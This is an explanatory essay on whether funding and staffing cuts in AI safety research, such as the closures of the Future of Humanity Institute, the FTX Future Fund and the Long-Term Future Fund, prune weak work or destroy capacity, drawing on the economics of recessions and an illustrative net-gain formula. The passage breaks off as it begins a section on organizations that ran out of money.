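# Contractions in AI safety research: healthy pruning or damaging loss?

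## What counts as a contraction in AI safety research

AI safety research is the study of how to keep highly capable AI systems from doing severe harm. The harm might come from a system that pursues goals its makers did not intend, from people who misuse it, or from humans losing control of it. Researchers train models to behave as intended (alignment), explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings (interpretability) and test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a similar definition when they had language models sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences by title and abstract. Safety was the main subject of 6.4% of the papers accepted in 2025. That figure excludes work published elsewhere, and it depends on how broadly one defines safety. Silva and Oduro themselves object to a notion of safety that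 leaves racial discrimination to the neighbouring field of AI ethics.

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind keep safety teams close to the teams that build their models. Nonprofits such as Redwood Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) work outside the companies, as do university groups and government bodies like the UK AI Security Institute. Training programmes supply people to all of them. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians to join the field, points beginners to MATS and SPAR, two programmes that pair newcomers with mentors for a first project. The companies' safety teams are small compared with the companies themselves. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, the columnist Olson (2026) roughly estimated that the people working on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight.

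Companies pay for their own teams, but much of the other funding comes from philanthropy, where the dominant donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running list kept by a grantmaking platform, puts the next largest funders, the OpenAI Foundation and Longview Philanthropy, at about $250 million and $200 million. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the total that Manifund estimates for the thirteen funders in its main table. Governments also contribute, and the UK institute runs a pooled fund of over £27 million for alignment research, backed in part by companies and foundations.

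### Terms

A contraction is a fall in the number of people or organizations working on a body of research, or in its funding, even if the wider field is growing. The body of research can be as narrow as a single agenda, meaning a connected line of research that one or more groups pursue towards a stated goal.

A contraction counts as pruning if the field then produces more of value than it would have without the contraction. This is hard to prove or refute because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Improvement after the cut is not enough to show pruning, since a field whose budget triples will probably do better after almost any cut. A sound reason for the cut is not enough either. A team may be right that its agenda was failing, but the field may still be worse off if the whole team leaves for unrelated jobs.

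Whether a closure counts as a contraction therefore depends heavily on transfer, the movement of released people and money to other work in the same field. The closure of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which had made small grants since 2017, is a simple example involving money. In *Closing the LTFF*, published in August 2026, one of its managers explained that they had other work they thought more valuable, and that some of their favourite grants, for instance to individuals or for-profit companies, created legal risk for the charity that housed the fund. By Manifund's account, about $2.8 million of the remaining $3.7 million goes to existing applicants, mostly through a new joint funding round called Lightcone Commons, and the other $0.9 million goes to start a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, so the balance stays in the field. Future donations may not transfer as readily. In *Our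 plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, the charity adviser Giving What We Can declined to rely on its evaluation of the old fund when judging the new one, since the team and the scope had changed.

Research capacity is the trained people, working teams, tools and institutions that allow researchers to pursue an agenda. It is harder to move than money. If five colleagues take good jobs at five different safety organizations, their team no longer exists, even though all of them still work in AI safety.

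A reorganization in which everyone keeps a job is not in itself a contraction, though the two can look alike from outside. OpenAI's changes in the summer of 2026 are a disputed example. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company merged its safety and research groups in July as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI denied this. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for the work, divided by subject, and nobody appears to have lost a job.

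Whether such a case counts as a contraction depends on whether less time and money now goes to the research. Neither the newspaper's account, as relayed by The Next Web, nor OpenAI's denial included a headcount or a budget, so the question remains open. People can keep their jobs while the research shrinks, if their new managers assign them other work. A reorganization can also reduce capacity without reducing headcount, because a working team is part of capacity. The Next Web raised its own concern that no single team sees all the risks together any longer.

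### Five kinds of contraction

Contractions in AI safety have come about in five main ways:

- A team ends its own agenda. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), the institute's leaders wrote that the research they had begun in 2017 had "largely failed" and that they would stop focusing on it.
- An organization runs out of money. Arkose, a nonprofit that had held one-on-one calls with 311 experienced machine learning professionals to draw them into safety research, shut down for lack of funding, as it announced in *Arkose is closing*.
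- A company disperses a team. OpenAI dissolved its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, in 2024.
- A funder collapses or changes its remit. The staff of the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, resigned in November 2022 and warned that the fund would probably fail to honour many grants it had promised, Fortune (2022) reported.
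- A government or university cuts. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped renewing staff contracts at its Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in April 2024, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's own website.

The kinds of contraction differ in who made the decision and how much that person knew about the research. MIRI's leaders were judging work they had done themselves. FTX's failure had nothing to do with the quality of the work the Future Fund supported, so it was a funding shock, meaning a sudden loss of money for reasons unrelated to the work. Many cases fall between these two. Arkose applied to every major funder of its kind of work and got little or no feedback, so an outsider cannot tell whether the funders thought the work was weak or risky, or preferred something else. AI Safety Support, a group that helped newcomers, ran out of money while waiting for a grant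 decision. A commenter on *Shutting down AI Safety Support* cited burnout as another cause.

A contraction can also happen gradually. The Oxford institute spent about four years under a freeze on hiring and fundraising before it closed. MIRI kept publishing some theoretical work after 2020 and made a larger shift towards policy and public outreach with its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*.

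The table lists the main events, including two at OpenAI that may be no more than reorganizations.

| Date | Event | Kind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy freezes hiring and fundraising at the Future of Humanity Institute | University cut | Future of Humanity Institute |
| December 2020 | MIRI stops focusing on the research directions it began in 2017 | Team ends its own agenda | MIRI |
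| November 2022 | FTX Future Fund staff resign | Funder collapses | Fortune |
| 2024 | MIRI turns from technical research towards policy and outreach | Team ends its own agenda | *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* |
| 16 April 2024 | The Future of Humanity Institute closes | University cut | Future of Humanity Institute |
| 2024 | OpenAI dissolves its superalignment team, then its AGI readiness team | Company disperses a team | The Next Web |
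| About mid-2025 | Arkose closes | Organization runs out of money | *Arkose is closing* |
| July 2026 | OpenAI merges safety into research | Reorganization | Stan |
| End of July 2026 | OpenAI reportedly disbands its Preparedness team; the company denies it | Disputed | The Next Web |
| August 2026 | The Long-Term Future Fund announces its closure | Funder closes | *Closing the LTFF* |
| 2026 | Longview Philanthropy moves to close its Emerging Challenges Fund | Funder changes its remit | Giving What We Can |
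| By November 2026 | The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, set up in 2023 with over $10 million, appears to be winding down | Funder closes | Manifund |

### The two positions

People who regard contractions as mostly healthy point to the shortage of able researchers. Someone who spends three years on an agenda that is going nowhere can't use that time for a better one, and the loss is worse if powerful AI may arrive soon. MIRI gave this reason when it changed course in 2020, arguing that alignment researchers are working to a deadline, so a team that moves too slowly should give up and try something with a real chance of mattering in time. Several readers of its 2024 update praised the institute for changing course again. Similar reasoning applies to donors. Coefficient Giving expects to keep refusing many proposals, including good ones, so that it can put its money and staff time into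 the bets it considers most important. On this view, closures let a young field correct its mistakes. Without them, the field would slowly fill with projects that survive only because somebody once agreed to fund them.

The other camp thinks a cut usually destroys more than it frees for other work. A good team takes years to assemble, and its members never write down much of what they know, including why an approach nearly worked. When the team breaks up, whoever returns to the problem has to start nearly from scratch. This camp also doubts that the right things get cut. Funding can disappear for reasons unrelated to the research, as it did at FTX, and even a deliberate decision not to fund something may rest on a hurried review. One commenter on Arkose's announcement knew of no other organization filling its niche and thought the evidence suggested it was doing a good job. Graduate students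 who see respected institutes close and grants fall through may also reasonably choose a more stable profession, and nobody will record that loss.

The field's growth does not answer the second camp, because a field can grow overall while losing a research agenda. Suppose 200 researchers join a field of 1,000 in a year, and the only five people who understand a particular agenda leave. Headcount rises by almost a fifth, but the newcomers cannot easily take up the agenda because the people who could have taught them have gone. Whether this matters depends on what the agenda was worth, which headcount does not measure.

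Something similar happened to small grants. Coefficient Giving more than doubled its AI safety commitments in 2025, to $351 million. In the same year, the LTFF's recorded grants fell to 20, from between 100 and 200 a year, and their value fell to $1.2 million from $5–6 million. These were mostly grants of $10,000 to $150,000 for individuals and new projects. Coefficient Giving has lately favoured much larger grants, and it made most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million in 2026. Other sources of small grants stayed open, including Manifund's platform, and in 2026 the training organization BlueDot Impact began giving them out in bulk, with about $9 million across more than 1,200 grants by November. The gap may therefore have been short, but the field's record budget would have done little for an applicant who needed help with living costs in mid-2025.

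Timing also matters for organizations. Coefficient Giving argues that they need time to hire and plan, so money is worth more today than in two years. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* adds that a lot of philanthropic money is probably coming and that the field has too few organizations to absorb it. Growth makes it easier for people who lose a job to find another in the field, since Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. But it also makes closing an effective organization more damaging, because new money cannot immediately replace it.

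## The argument for pruning and the four conditions it needs

People who call a contraction healthy are applying an old argument about recessions to research teams. The economist Joseph Schumpeter held that slumps are useful because the least efficient firms tend to go under first when demand falls, which frees their workers and capital for better firms. *The ‘cleansing effect’ of recessions* (LSE Business Review, 2017) quotes him calling recessions "perhaps undesirable" forms of "something which has to be done", by which he meant adjusting to earlier economic change.

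The argument has always had critics, including Brad DeLong. In Equitable Growth's *More Musings on “Monetary Economics”*, he admired many of Schumpeter's insights but thought the central belief was wrong. DeLong thinks an economy can restructure without a wave of bankruptcies that first throws people out of work.

### The cleansing effect

Caballero and Hammour (1994), in *The Cleansing Effect of Recessions*, turned the idea into a model they could compare with data. In the model, each factory always keeps the technology it opened with, so older factories produce less for the same cost. Old and new factories coexist because opening one is expensive. When demand falls, the industry can close old factories sooner or open fewer new ones.

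A slump may or may not close old factories early. If a new factory costs the same however fast the industry is building, the drop in openings absorbs the whole shock, which Caballero and Hammour call insulation. Old factories close early only if building quickly costs extra, because firms then keep building during the slump to avoid an expensive rush later. In US manufacturing data from 1972 to 1986, job destruction responded to changes in output about 1.8 times as strongly as job creation did. The insulation was evidently far from complete, and Caballero and Hammour concluded that recessions are times when outdated techniques get "pruned out of the productive system".

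Their most vivid example comes from other economists' work on American car makers in the Great Depression. Plant closures accounted for a third of the industry's job losses, and most of the closures were permanent. The plants that closed were mainly small workshops that still relied on skilled craftsmen, while plants that had switched to mass production were more likely to survive.

The effect is small, though. Caballero and Hammour estimate that destroying the least productive 10% of an industry's jobs raises average productivity by only 1.1%. Total output would fall by about 9% unless the people who lost those jobs found work elsewhere. A research field that closes its weakest tenth will also look better on average immediately, but whether it produces more of value depends on what the people who are let go do next.

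Caballero and Hammour warned readers not to infer that recessions are desirable, and their later work was more pessimistic. *The Cost of Recessions Revisited* found that recessions reduce total restructuring over time. *Creative Destruction and Development* (2000) found signs that crises freeze restructuring because finance is tight in the aftermath.

Something close to insulation happens in research. When an institute meets a budget cut by freezing recruitment, it turns away newcomers and protects all its existing projects, good and bad, so the contraction produces hardly any cleansing.

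### Poor matches, early deaths and the Great Recession

In *The Sullying Effect of Recessions*, Barlevy (2002) notes that the jobs employers create in recessions tend to be badly paid and temporary, whereas job quality should rise if only the good jobs survive. Barlevy argues that people often find work that suits them by changing employers. Far fewer people make these moves in a recession, so more of them stay in poor matches. In Barlevy's calibrated model, this "sullying" effect was probably much larger than the cleansing effect.

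*Cyclical Worker Flows* (Haltiwanger, Hyatt and colleagues, 2022) later measured both effects using payroll records from 28 US states. In early 2006, direct moves between jobs added about 0.13% a quarter to productivity by moving people to more productive firms. By the second quarter of 2009, this had fallen to 0.02%. Over the same period, flows into and out of joblessness went from subtracting 0.10% to adding 0.08%, because weak firms were shedding the most workers. Cleansing outweighed sullying while unemployment was rising, but the reverse was true while unemployment stayed above trend, well into the recovery. *Cyclical Job Ladders by Firm Size and Firm Wage* (Haltiwanger, Hyatt and colleagues, 2018) had already found that net movement of workers to higher-paying firms fell to zero in the Great Recession, which began at the end of 2007.

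Baley, Figueiredo and Ulbricht (2022), in *Mismatch Cycles*, supported the cleansing view of recessions, with a qualification that matters for research. In their model of the US labour market, a recession raises the productivity of people who keep their jobs by 1.4%, because employers let underqualified workers go, but lowers the productivity of new hires by 0.9%. Both results come from the same layoffs, since people who lose a job they were struggling with tend to try a different kind of work, where neither they nor their employers know how good they will be. In the model, people forced to change careers by a job loss still earn 19% less five years later, and about 10% less after ten. Huckfeldt, in *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions*, likewise found that the cost of losing a job falls mainly on people who end up in lower-skill occupations, and that such moves are more common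 in recessions.

Another worry is that recessions close the wrong firms. Ouyang (2008), in *The Scarring Effect of Recessions*, pointed out that young plants account for most of the extra closures. In one quarter of 1984, the exit rate of US manufacturing plants up to a year old rose from 1.35% to 3.41%, while the rate for plants aged ten or more rose from 0.35% to 0.36%. In Ouyang's model, about 12% of new firms are good, and these are 75% more productive than the rest, but no firm knows at the start which kind it is. Each quarter it has roughly a 5% chance of finding out, so the average wait is more than four years. A recession makes unproven firms close sooner, including some good ones that haven't yet found out they are good.

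In Ouyang's model, fitted to US manufacturing, the loss of outdated technology alone raised average productivity by 0.13%. Once Ouyang included the good firms that closed young, average productivity fell by 0.06%. The economists writing in LSE Business Review drew a similar lesson from their own model: a young firm's current profits may be a poor guide to its potential, so it should not close too early.

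Foster, Grim and Haltiwanger (2016), in *Reallocation in the Great Recession*, examined whether that recession had a cleansing effect. They followed US manufacturing plants from 1981 to 2010 and compared plants well above their industry's average productivity with plants equally far below it. In a year with no change in unemployment, the more productive plants outgrew the less productive ones by about 11 percentage points. The gap widened to more than 15 points in sharp downturns before 2007, as the cleansing hypothesis predicts, but only to about 12 points in equally sharp downturns during the Great Recession.

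Foster and colleagues then estimated that the shift of jobs between existing plants added about 2.1% to productivity in a normal year, 2.9% in a sharp downturn before 2007 and 2.1% in a sharp downturn during the Great Recession. So where the Great Recession hit hard, jobs moved to more productive plants no faster than in a normal year. Tight credit may be one reason, because even a productive firm can close if it can't borrow.

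The 2.1% figure for a normal year is also a problem for Schumpeter's argument. Most of the shift from weak plants to strong ones happens without any slump, and Haltiwanger and colleagues found that productive firms grow in good times mainly by hiring people away from weaker ones. A growing research field can improve in the same way if its best teams recruit from its worst. The fair comparison for a contraction is therefore a field in which people already move between teams.

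The economists disagree about which effect is larger, and many of the effects they estimate are a small fraction of a percent. They also studied businesses, where customer spending gives at least a rough measure of value, and AI safety research has no measure as convenient. The same mechanisms plausibly operate in research teams, but the percentages can't be applied to them.

### The four conditions

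For a research field, the case for pruning rests on four premises:

1. Cuts fall mostly on weaker work (selection).
2. The people and money that the cuts release go to better work in the same field (transfer).
3. If a cut turns out to be a mistake, someone can reopen the agenda in time for it to matter (restart cost).
4. The cuts put off few good entrants (entry).

The argument for pruning requires cuts to fall mainly on weaker work. If cuts are random, the people who lose their jobs were on average doing average work, and at best they can expect to do average work elsewhere after losing some months to the move. A donor's bankruptcy cuts roughly at random. Selection can also be worse than random. A new agenda, like one of Ouyang's young firms, has few results and few allies, so a funder in a hurry may drop it before an older, weaker one. The argument therefore depends heavily on how reliably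 reviewers can tell good research from bad.

Even perfect selection is not enough if transfer fails. Closing the weakest team does little for the field if all its members leave for unrelated jobs. Staying in the field doesn't guarantee a successful transfer either. A mathematician who moves from agent foundations (mathematical research on what goal-directed reasoning is and how it could be made trustworthy) to running experiments on language models may spend the first year as a beginner, much like the career changers in Baley and colleagues' model.

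Cutting an agenda by mistake matters more when the agenda is harder to restart. If three people could revive it in six months from good notes, funders could cut freely and correct their errors later, but the same error may be effectively permanent if the knowledge left with the team. Rebuilding times vary a great deal, and they can matter more than money, because an agenda that takes six years to rebuild won't help with a problem that arrives in three.

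The premise about entry concerns people who never worked for the closed team. If it is false, a field can make excellent cuts and still shrink later, because students may see the closures without knowing the reasons. Closures could also conceivably attract some students, who may prefer a field where they are less likely to spend a doctorate on a dead end.

The conditions are matters of degree, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Ending worthless work does no harm even if most of the team leaves, but ending decent work is healthy only if nearly everything else goes well.

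### A formula for the net gain

A simple formula shows how the conditions combine:

Net gain = c × T × [r × v1 × (1 − d/T) − v0] − q × K − n × w

The bracket compares two futures for each released person. If the agenda stays open, the person goes on producing v0 a year. If it closes, the person has a chance r of staying in the field, in which case they lose d years to the move and then produce v1 a year until the horizon T. People who leave count as producing nothing for the field. The last two terms subtract the expected cost of reopening the agenda and the value lost when potential entrants stay away.

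The inputs below are made up for illustration. One unit of value is what one member of the closed team produced in a year.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| c | People released | 10 |
| T | Horizon, in years | 5 |
| r | Share who stay in the field | 0.8 |
| v0 | Yearly output per person before the closure | 1 |
| v1 | Yearly output per person afterwards | 1.5 |
| d | Years lost in moving | 0.5 |
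| q | Chance that the field later needs the closed agenda | 0.1 |
| K | Cost of restarting it | 30 |
| n | Good entrants lost | 1 |
| w | Value of each lost entrant | 2 |

If the team had stayed together, its ten people would have produced 50 units in five years. After the closure, eight of them work for four and a half years at 1.5 units a year and produce 54, a transfer gain of 4. But the field loses an expected 0.1 × 30 = 3 units to restarting and 2 more from the lost entrant. The closure therefore leaves the field 1 unit worse off, even though the people who stayed became 50% more productive.

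If all ten stay, the transfer gain rises to 17.5 and the net result to +12.5. The break-even share is about 81%, so in a team of ten one person's decision can change the sign. Other inputs matter as well:

| Change from the illustrative values | Net result |
|---|---|
| None | −1 |
| Everyone stays in the field (r = 1) | +12.5 |
| The closed work was half as valuable (v0 = 0.5) | +24 |
| The closed work was 20% more valuable (v0 = 1.2) | −11 |
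| The cut was random, and people move to work of equal value (v1 = 1) | −19 |
| Moving takes a full year (d = 1) | −7 |
| The horizon is two years (T = 2) | −7 |
| Three good entrants stay away (n = 3) | −5 |

In this example, selection affects the result most, through v0, the value of the closed work. Halving v0 improves the result more than keeping every member of the team does.

The two-year row complicates MIRI's case for giving up slow work when time is short, because a short horizon also leaves less time to make up the months lost in switching to new work. In the example, the result over two years is −2.5 even if all ten people stay. When time is short, closing an agenda is worthwhile only if the new work is much better than the old or people can switch almost at once.

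The formula counts people but not money, which can bias the result in either direction. If the funder keeps the budget in the field, the salaries of the two people who left can pay for two newcomers. If each newcomer produced 1 unit a year for four years, together they would add 8 units and change the result from −1 to +7. The freed salaries would add much less in a field that is short of good people rather than money, and Coefficient Giving considers AI safety to be such a field.

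### When new hires displace other people

The formula also assumes that when a released researcher takes another job, all the work they do there adds to the field's output. This is true if the job is newly created or would otherwise have stayed empty, but not if the employer has a fixed budget, because hiring that researcher then means not hiring someone else.

Suppose four of the eight people who stay take posts that other good candidates would have filled, and that each of those candidates would have produced 1.2 units a year. If those candidates leave the field, it loses 4 × 1.2 × 4.5 = 21.6 units, and the net result drops from −1 to −22.6. If they find other posts in the field, they may displace other people in turn. The displacement stops only when someone takes a post that would have stayed empty or leaves the field.

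Haltiwanger and colleagues' accounting follows the same logic. A firm can grow by hiring from its rivals, but these hires cancel out across the whole economy because each one is also a departure. Total employment grows only when firms hire people who weren't working. Similarly, counting former team members with new jobs can overstate transfer in a research field if the count ignores the people who didn't get those jobs.

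Displacement depends partly on the source of the cut. It may be slight if a funder closes one agenda to pay for another, because the posts move with the money. But when the money disappears, as it did when FTX collapsed, the people who lose their grants compete for posts that already existed.

### When most of the value lies in rare successes

Different kinds of research can have the same average, such as v0 = 1. One agenda might produce a steady 50 units over five years. Another might have a one-in-twenty chance of a result worth 1,000 units and otherwise produce nothing. Both have an expected value of 50 units, but in 19 cases out of 20, a reviewer looking back at the second agenda will find no results after five years of work.

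Suppose a funder closes twenty agendas of this risky kind, exactly one of which would have succeeded, with the other inputs as before. Each of the nineteen correct closures gains 49 units, because the released people's new work adds 54 and restart risk and lost entrants subtract 5. The mistaken closure loses 951 units. The correct closures gain 931 units in total, so the field ends up 20 units worse off even though the funder was right 95% of the time.

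Closing a long shot can still be the right decision. If the chance of success were one in forty, the same closures would come out well ahead on average. But a track record of failures can hardly distinguish one in twenty from one in forty, and the decision depends on the difference. A funder's success rate is a poor guide too, because nobody sees the breakthrough that a closed agenda would have made, and so the funder will remember all twenty closures as sensible.

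Ouyang's model produces a net loss under much milder assumptions, with about one firm in eight being good and good firms less than twice as productive as bad ones. A mistaken cut does more damage in a field that depends more heavily on exceptional results.

### The value of waiting

Besides closing an agenda now or keeping it open throughout, a funder can wait and decide later. This option has value of its own when a closure is hard to reverse.

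The standard account comes from the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, whose book *Investment under Uncertainty* treats a decision to invest like a financial option, a right to do something later without having to do it. A firm that could build a plant holds such an option. Once it builds, it can no longer wait to see how demand turns out. Pindyck wrote that investing "kills" the option, and that the firm should count the option's lost value as part of the cost of the plant. A firm that follows the usual rule of investing whenever the benefits exceed the costs would then invest too early.

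Closing something down works in much the same way. Dixit and Pindyck's article *The Options Approach to Capital Investment* notes that a company which shuts a loss-making operation is also investing, since it must spend money to get out, such as on severance pay. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, applied the same analysis to starting a project and to scrapping one. They found that, under reasonable assumptions, it can be best to wait until an investment's benefits are twice its costs.

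An example, again with invented numbers, shows where the value comes from. A funder thinks an agenda is 80% likely to be a dead end. Closing a dead end would gain the field 20 units, and closing a good agenda would lose it 60. Closing today has an expected gain of 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 60 = 4, so it is better than never closing. But suppose one more year of work would settle the question, and waiting that long would reduce the gain from closing a dead end by a fifth, to 16. The funder could then wait and close the agenda only if it is a dead end, for an expected gain of 0.8 × 16 = 12.8, about three times as much as closing today.

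This result depends on the restart cost. If the funder could easily reopen a good agenda, so that a mistaken closure cost only 10 units, closing at once would be worth 14 and there would be no reason to wait. Waiting can make sense because a funder who keeps an agenda going can still close it next year, while one who closes it may not be able to reopen it. Closing also tends to end the work that would have shown whether the closure was right.

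Waiting is useful only if the funder will learn something from it. A team whose results have been ambiguous for five years may well deliver a sixth ambiguous year, and anybody can argue for "one more year" every year. It helps to decide in advance what result would count as failure, and by when. Waiting also reduces the possible gain, in the example by 4 units a year, so it beats closing today only if the answer arrives within about three years and nine months. For people who expect very powerful AI soon, each year of delay loses more, so the case for waiting is weaker.

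A funder can also close most of an agenda and pay a few people to keep it alive. Suppose the funder in the earlier example releases eight of the ten researchers, and that keeping the other two cuts the restart cost from 30 units to 10. The transfer gain falls from 4 to 3.2, but the expected restart cost falls from 3 to 1, so the net result rises from −1 to +0.2.

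## Whether cuts fall on the weakest work

The value of the closed work affects the net gain most, so the case for pruning depends heavily on what determines who loses funding or jobs. In AI safety, the causes have included a fraud, a donor's limited attention, a quarrel with a university and a civil service rule about new employees. Some of the groups that closed also had weaknesses, which former staff have described.

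### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund began in February 2022 and planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. Fortune reported that the fund said it had awarded $160 million by 1 September. The *FTX Future Fund* entry in Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, lists 262 grants totaling $132 million over the first four months, with about $32 million going to AI safety, one of several causes the fund supported.

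It is unclear how much of that money never arrived. The wiki puts unpaid commitments at about $160 million, but this matches the fund's own total for everything it had awarded by September, and some grantees had certainly been paid. Reuters' *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023) described researchers who were trying to repay grants before anyone ordered them to. Others lost funding they were counting on, including Korbinian Kettnaker, a PhD student in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge, who told Reuters about having to drop out.

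The bankruptcy cut off good and bad projects alike, but a shock of this kind does most harm to people without reserves, who tend to be newcomers and independent researchers. The news organization ProPublica had a grant from another Bankman-Fried foundation, which put the remaining payments on hold. ProPublica's leaders told staff that they would use other resources to continue the work, an option that a student living on a single stipend does not have.

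Other donors then replaced part of the money, and they did choose whom to help. Open Philanthropy invited applications from affected grantees and recommended $753,162 for individuals' career transitions, as well as supporting organizations. Five new grantmaking bodies started up from the beginning of 2023, including Lightspeed Grants and Manifund's regranting programme, according to *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*. So even after a random cut, other donors can review the projects that lost funding and support the best ones, though this helps only people who can wait for the review.

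### Good Ventures narrows its grants

The collapse also left the field more dependent on Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz and the main source of Open Philanthropy's money. In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of smaller causes, which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It said that each new cause took its leaders' time and energy, and that they had taken on too many. It also said that the decision was "not reflective of the value of their work" and that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities.

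In an online discussion of *An update from Good Ventures*, Moskovitz said he had first tried to deal with troublesome grants one at a time, but he couldn't predict well enough, when a grant was made, how it would turn out. He therefore dropped whole areas where he had little conviction and expected the most trouble, which included stress, political exposure and time spent defending grants, as well as bad publicity. He explained that he no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationalist community, which formed around the forum LessWrong, "even if it seems to have positive EV" (expected value).

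Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, called the new policy a blacklist of methods and associations. He wanted Good Ventures to judge his group by its effect on AI risk, or to let Open Philanthropy's staff do so. He predicted that those staff would say they could no longer make many of their most valuable grants. The funders' side conceded that the new limits were real, at least until other donors appeared, but disputed the size of the change.

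Moskovitz's approach has some merit, because if a grant makes the rest of the field less credible, it does harm that a reviewer who looks only at the research will miss. His example was work on digital minds, which asks whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally. He thought it encouraged people to believe that AI safety was about machines becoming conscious. One critic replied that most of the recent bad press had concerned areas that Good Ventures was still funding. Neither side measured the effect on the field's credibility. Moskovitz was choosing what he was willing to stand behind, and he said that some of what he dropped was probably worth funding.

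Good Ventures' new limits excluded several groups, including Lightcone, MIRI, some Republican-leaning think tanks and researchers on digital minds. Other funders filled part of the gap. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, had planned to give $5–15 million in its next grant round and gave over $19 million. One adviser on that round still guessed that the excluded groups could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money, and that their projects had to be 1.5 to 3 times as good as other groups' projects to get funded. By that estimate, funders were rejecting some work that was better than work they still supported.

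Good Ventures loosened these limits in October 2025. It reopened to digital minds and to a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy, and agreed to consider some other areas, such as long-range strategy, case by case. Longview Philanthropy now has a fund for digital minds. Moskovitz is among the first donors to Lightcone Commons, the funding round that Habryka announced in 2026, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. A project could apply again if another donor had kept it going through those sixteen months.

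### The Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, had plenty of money when it began to shrink. In 2018 Open Philanthropy granted it £13.3 million, backed by what was then the Faculty of Philosophy's largest donation ever. Sandberg (2024) writes in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that much of the grant remained unspent because the faculty had too few administrators to handle the hiring and then froze it. FHI had about 40 staff at its peak, shortly before the pandemic. Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that by June 2022 its headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level.

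FHI's staff blamed the faculty. They joked about a unit of effort called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails. That was how many it had taken to get one small grant into their account after both the funder and the university had approved it. During the first wave of COVID-19, a donor offered money to expand a forecasting project led by the researcher Jan Kulveit, but the university's rules made the money too hard to accept, and the expansion never happened.

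The university also had complaints about FHI. Staff travelled without risk assessments, used the wrong email service and once forgot to cancel a guest's SIM card, so the faculty kept paying the monthly charges. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former staff member, wrote that FHI suffered heavily for being uncooperative. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter saying that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg, who worked at FHI almost from the start, concedes that it did not put enough effort into university politics.

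According to Bostrom, Oxford said it closed the institute because the university lacked the operational capacity to manage it. In 2023 the university had suspended Bostrom over an offensive email about race that he wrote in 1996, then concluded that he did not hold racist views. Bostrom says the university told him that the email played no part in the closure.

None of these reasons is a judgment of the quality of FHI's research, though the faculty and the institute did disagree about what good research was. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty cared about well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI cared about ideas that could improve the world. The Global Priorities Institute, a neighbouring group in the same faculty whose work looked more like ordinary academic philosophy, outlived FHI. This was a kind of selection, but by a standard that FHI's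 donors did not share.

The freeze also replaced a stricter kind of selection, in which people who knew the work decided who stayed. FHI hired people on two- or three-year contracts so that it could take risks on unusual candidates, and Sandberg estimates that it offered extensions to about 30% of them. Once hiring stopped, the institute could not replace those who left, however good the candidates were. Sandberg writes that it lost its lead researchers and a promising group of junior ones.

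### Cuts at NIST

In February 2025 the Trump administration was reportedly about to dismiss as many as 500 of the roughly 3,400 employees of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which housed the US AI Safety Institute. The cuts targeted employees still on probation, which usually lasts a year in US agencies. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, pointed out that this could be fatal for the safety institute, which had existed only since late 2023 and had most of its staff still on probation. A cut of about 15% to NIST could therefore have removed most of the institute's staff.

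Employees on probation are easy to cut because nobody has to judge their work and they have less protection against dismissal. But in a young field, choosing them is probably worse than drawing lots. A new institute staffed by recent recruits resembles the young factories in Ouyang's model, which closed in recessions before anyone could learn how good they were. Howard Lutnick, the incoming commerce secretary responsible for NIST, had praised its AI work at his confirmation hearing a few weeks earlier, so the threat hardly reflected a low opinion of that work at the top of the department.

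The safety institute survived under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but it remains weak. Its director resigned in July 2026 after three months, and NIST's director took over temporarily, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). By November, the "tiny" division still had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had staff reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Congress may make the center more secure. In June, a House committee approved a bill that would write it into law and authorize funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

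### Organizations that ran out of money

Weak work seems a more plausible explanation when a nonprofit closes because no donor will support it, since several funders have usually looked at the work and declined. Four closures suggest that this explanation is sometimes right and sometimes badly wrong.

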